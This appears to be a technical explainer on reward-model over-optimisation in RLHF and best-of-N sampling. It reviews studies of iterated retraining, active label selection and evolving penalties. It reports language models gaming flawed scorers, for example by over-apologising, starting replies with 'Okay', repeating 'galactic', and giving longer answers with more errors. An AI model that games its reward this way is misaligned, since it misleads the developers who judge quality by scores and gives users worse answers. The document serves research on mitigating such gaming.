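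Fresh comparisons also need to pair answers that differ in the feature the reward model overvalues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. If annotators compare two answers that both apologise, the bonus for apologising cancels out of the score difference, so their choice can't correct that bonus. Comparing a high-scoring apology with an ordinary answer would expose the error.

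### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much repeatedly renewing the scorer reduces over-optimisation. They tested this in training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not in best-of-N sampling.

A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it. The language model had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

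| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward model used to train the language model | Latest, a combination of every round's scores, or an average of every round's weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point for the language model | Original model, latest model, or a blend | The original model was most robust |

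Over-optimisation declined over the rounds. In the first round, the average gold reward fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the average gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, whichever comparisons the researchers used, as long as they restarted from the original model.

Using all the comparisons may have an advantage partly because it provides more data, since the fourth reward model trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. Training on only the latest round is better evidence that fresh labels help. It also prevented the collapse, with the same number of labels as in the first round and the same starting point for the language model. The main difference was which answers the labels covered.

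Gains levelled off after about three rounds. By then the proxy and gold rewards were closer together, so there was less error for each new set of labels to correct. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every combination of choices. In each round, the proxy and gold score distributions diverged again as the language model moved far from its starting point.

Restarting from the original model was robust because it discarded any exploits learned in earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, it couldn't recover from early over-optimisation, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had also become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. The blend improved steadily, but the worst runs still didn't recover. However, restarting also discards useful progress,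 which limits how far the model can improve over several rounds.

Best-of-N always samples from the unchanged base model, so it restarts in this way automatically. This gives it the same protection from inherited exploits, but it can't build on the gains from earlier rounds. The findings about which comparisons to keep should carry over more directly, since both methods need a reward model that is accurate on high-scoring answers.

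Renewing the scorer would probably help best-of-N sampling less than it helped training. Best-of-1,000 moves at most 5.9 nats from the base model, far less than the 200 nats at which training collapsed. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, but the gap is so large that there would probably be less damage to prevent at ordinary values of N.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh and old labels in equal numbers in a larger training experiment. The experiment used a 9-billion-parameter language model and a simulator of human choices built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training with labels only on the starting model's answers needed more than 200,000 labels to match what the paper's best method achieved with fewer than 20,000.

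That method updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. It also chose the pairs whose labels would be most informative, so fresh labels don't account for the whole saving. A version that updated just as often but labelled random pairs still did much better than training on a fixed set. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, extrapolating far beyond their data.

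### Renewing the scorer in best-of-N

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) updated the scorer, a reward model, between rounds of best-of-N sampling. For each prompt, the small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and the system chose two of them for a simulated human to compare. The researchers updated the reward model after every 32 comparisons. To test it, they used it to pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt and measured how often the simulator preferred that answer to an ordinary one.

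All the methods in the experiment renewed the scorer equally often. They differed in which two answers received a label:

| How the system chose the two answers | Result |
|---|---|
| At random | Learned more slowly than the best methods |
| Favouring high scores | Best of the methods that used a single reward estimate |
| The pair whose outcome was most uncertain | Very good early on, then fell far behind the leader |
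| Two answers that each had a chance of being the best | Best overall |

Of the ways to choose which answers to label, favouring those with high scores comes closest to labelling the best-of-N winners. It works better than choosing at random, which is direct evidence that, in best-of-N, labels on high-scoring answers are more useful than labels on ordinary ones.

If the scorer underrates a good answer, that answer is rarely selected, so people rarely get to correct the mistake. The method that did best reduces this problem with ten small reward networks. It picks one network at random and takes the answer that network scores highest, then keeps picking networks at random until one gives a different answer the top score. An answer that only some of the networks score highly can therefore still get a label. With this method, about 3,000 labels matched the results of 30,000 labels on randomly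 chosen answers.

The most-uncertain-pair method fell behind because it used labels on answers that the scorer could already identify as poor, and scoring those answers more precisely doesn't help to choose the best one.

The win rate levelled off for every method. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reward models, which were small networks attached to an unchanged language model. If they are right, more labels would help little without a larger reward model.

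The experiment kept N at 100, so it doesn't show whether renewing the scorer changes the N at which true reward starts to fall. Testing that would require plotting true reward against N after each round of retraining. The same simulator supplied the labels and graded the results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a more independent check, with two separate reward models as judges, and also finds that choosing labels carefully improves best-of-8 results.

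Frequent retraining can help even when annotators label ordinary answers. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) retrained reward models after every 125 to 1,000 labels and tested them with best-of-500. Smaller batches gave better results with their two best methods of choosing comparisons, because each retrained model helped choose the next batch. The other methods showed no clear trend. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so the main expense in practice would be the annotators' time.

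### Penalties for recurring flaws

Developers can also amend a scorer without retraining it. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, described a method called Dynalize that does this while a language model trains:

1. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for flaws in the higher-scoring ones.
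2. It can add one penalty to a list, worded so that a judge can check for the flaw in a single answer.
3. A smaller model checks each new answer against the list, and the system subtracts half a point for every penalty that applies.
4. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The researchers tested the method on counselling replies and short stories. They evaluated each task with its own benchmark, which they had not used in training. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the writing benchmark.

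| Training reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while benchmark results fell. Adding the penalties led to a higher benchmark peak and a smaller decline, although the reward model's scores were lower. Early stopping without the penalties couldn't have matched this, since even the best checkpoint trained that way did worse on the benchmark than the final checkpoint trained with them.

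GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded both benchmarks. Baldo and colleagues had two other models regrade the counselling conversations, and both sets of grades also showed that the penalties helped. Human ratings and repeated training runs would be stronger checks.

Some of the flaws are visible only across many answers. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". An annotator comparing two replies may see nothing wrong with "Okay", but a reviewer reading 32 is more likely to notice the repetition.

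Best-of-N could subtract the same penalties from each candidate's score, but Baldo and colleagues didn't test this. The penalties would matter only for flaws that the base model's answers already contain.

Zhang and colleagues revise a written checklist instead. One model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, scores a pool of strong answers, and adds criteria that separate the top two. It then rescores the pool and repeats. In health-related training, the most refined checklists raised the win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. They delayed over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rate, though scores on a separate health benchmark also rose.

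*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 checklist criteria and finds that most of the weight rewards including something rather than avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though this doesn't prove that the imbalance was the cause. Penalties like those in Dynalize add avoidance criteria.

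### Shared errors and new exploits

Fresh labels can't correct an error that the judges share with the scorer. Suppose formatting leads annotators to prefer the overrated answers in the opening example to correct ones 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will still rank the overrated answers higher, however many labels they provide. Gold-model experiments can't reveal these shared errors, so they may overstate how well renewing the scorer would work with human annotators.

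Some methods renew the scorer without new human labels, but they depend on another source of information. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) trains an image scorer to prefer a fixed set of target pictures to the latest generator's output. The scorer improved with each round, but the gains became marginal after several rounds. The scorer can learn what makes a picture resemble the target set, but it gets no new information about what people want.

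Repairing known flaws may also leave other flaws to exploit. Baldo and colleagues used the flaws Dynalize had found to build about 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000, and retrained the counselling reward model. They then trained a language model against it. The benchmark score again rose, then fell, while the reward kept climbing, and most of the flaws were new.

The new comparisons had no human labels. The preferred answer in each pair had to trigger no penalties and score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data could preserve some of that model's errors. Fresh human judgments might have worked better. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not reveal that the repaired model was still easy to exploit.

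In best-of-N, a partly repaired scorer can also fail again at larger N. If retraining corrects the scores of nine-tenths of the overrated answers in the opening example, best-of-1,000 is right 90% of the time instead of 37%, but accuracy falls back to 37% at N = 10,000. Developers who plan to increase N therefore need new labels on the answers that win at the larger N.
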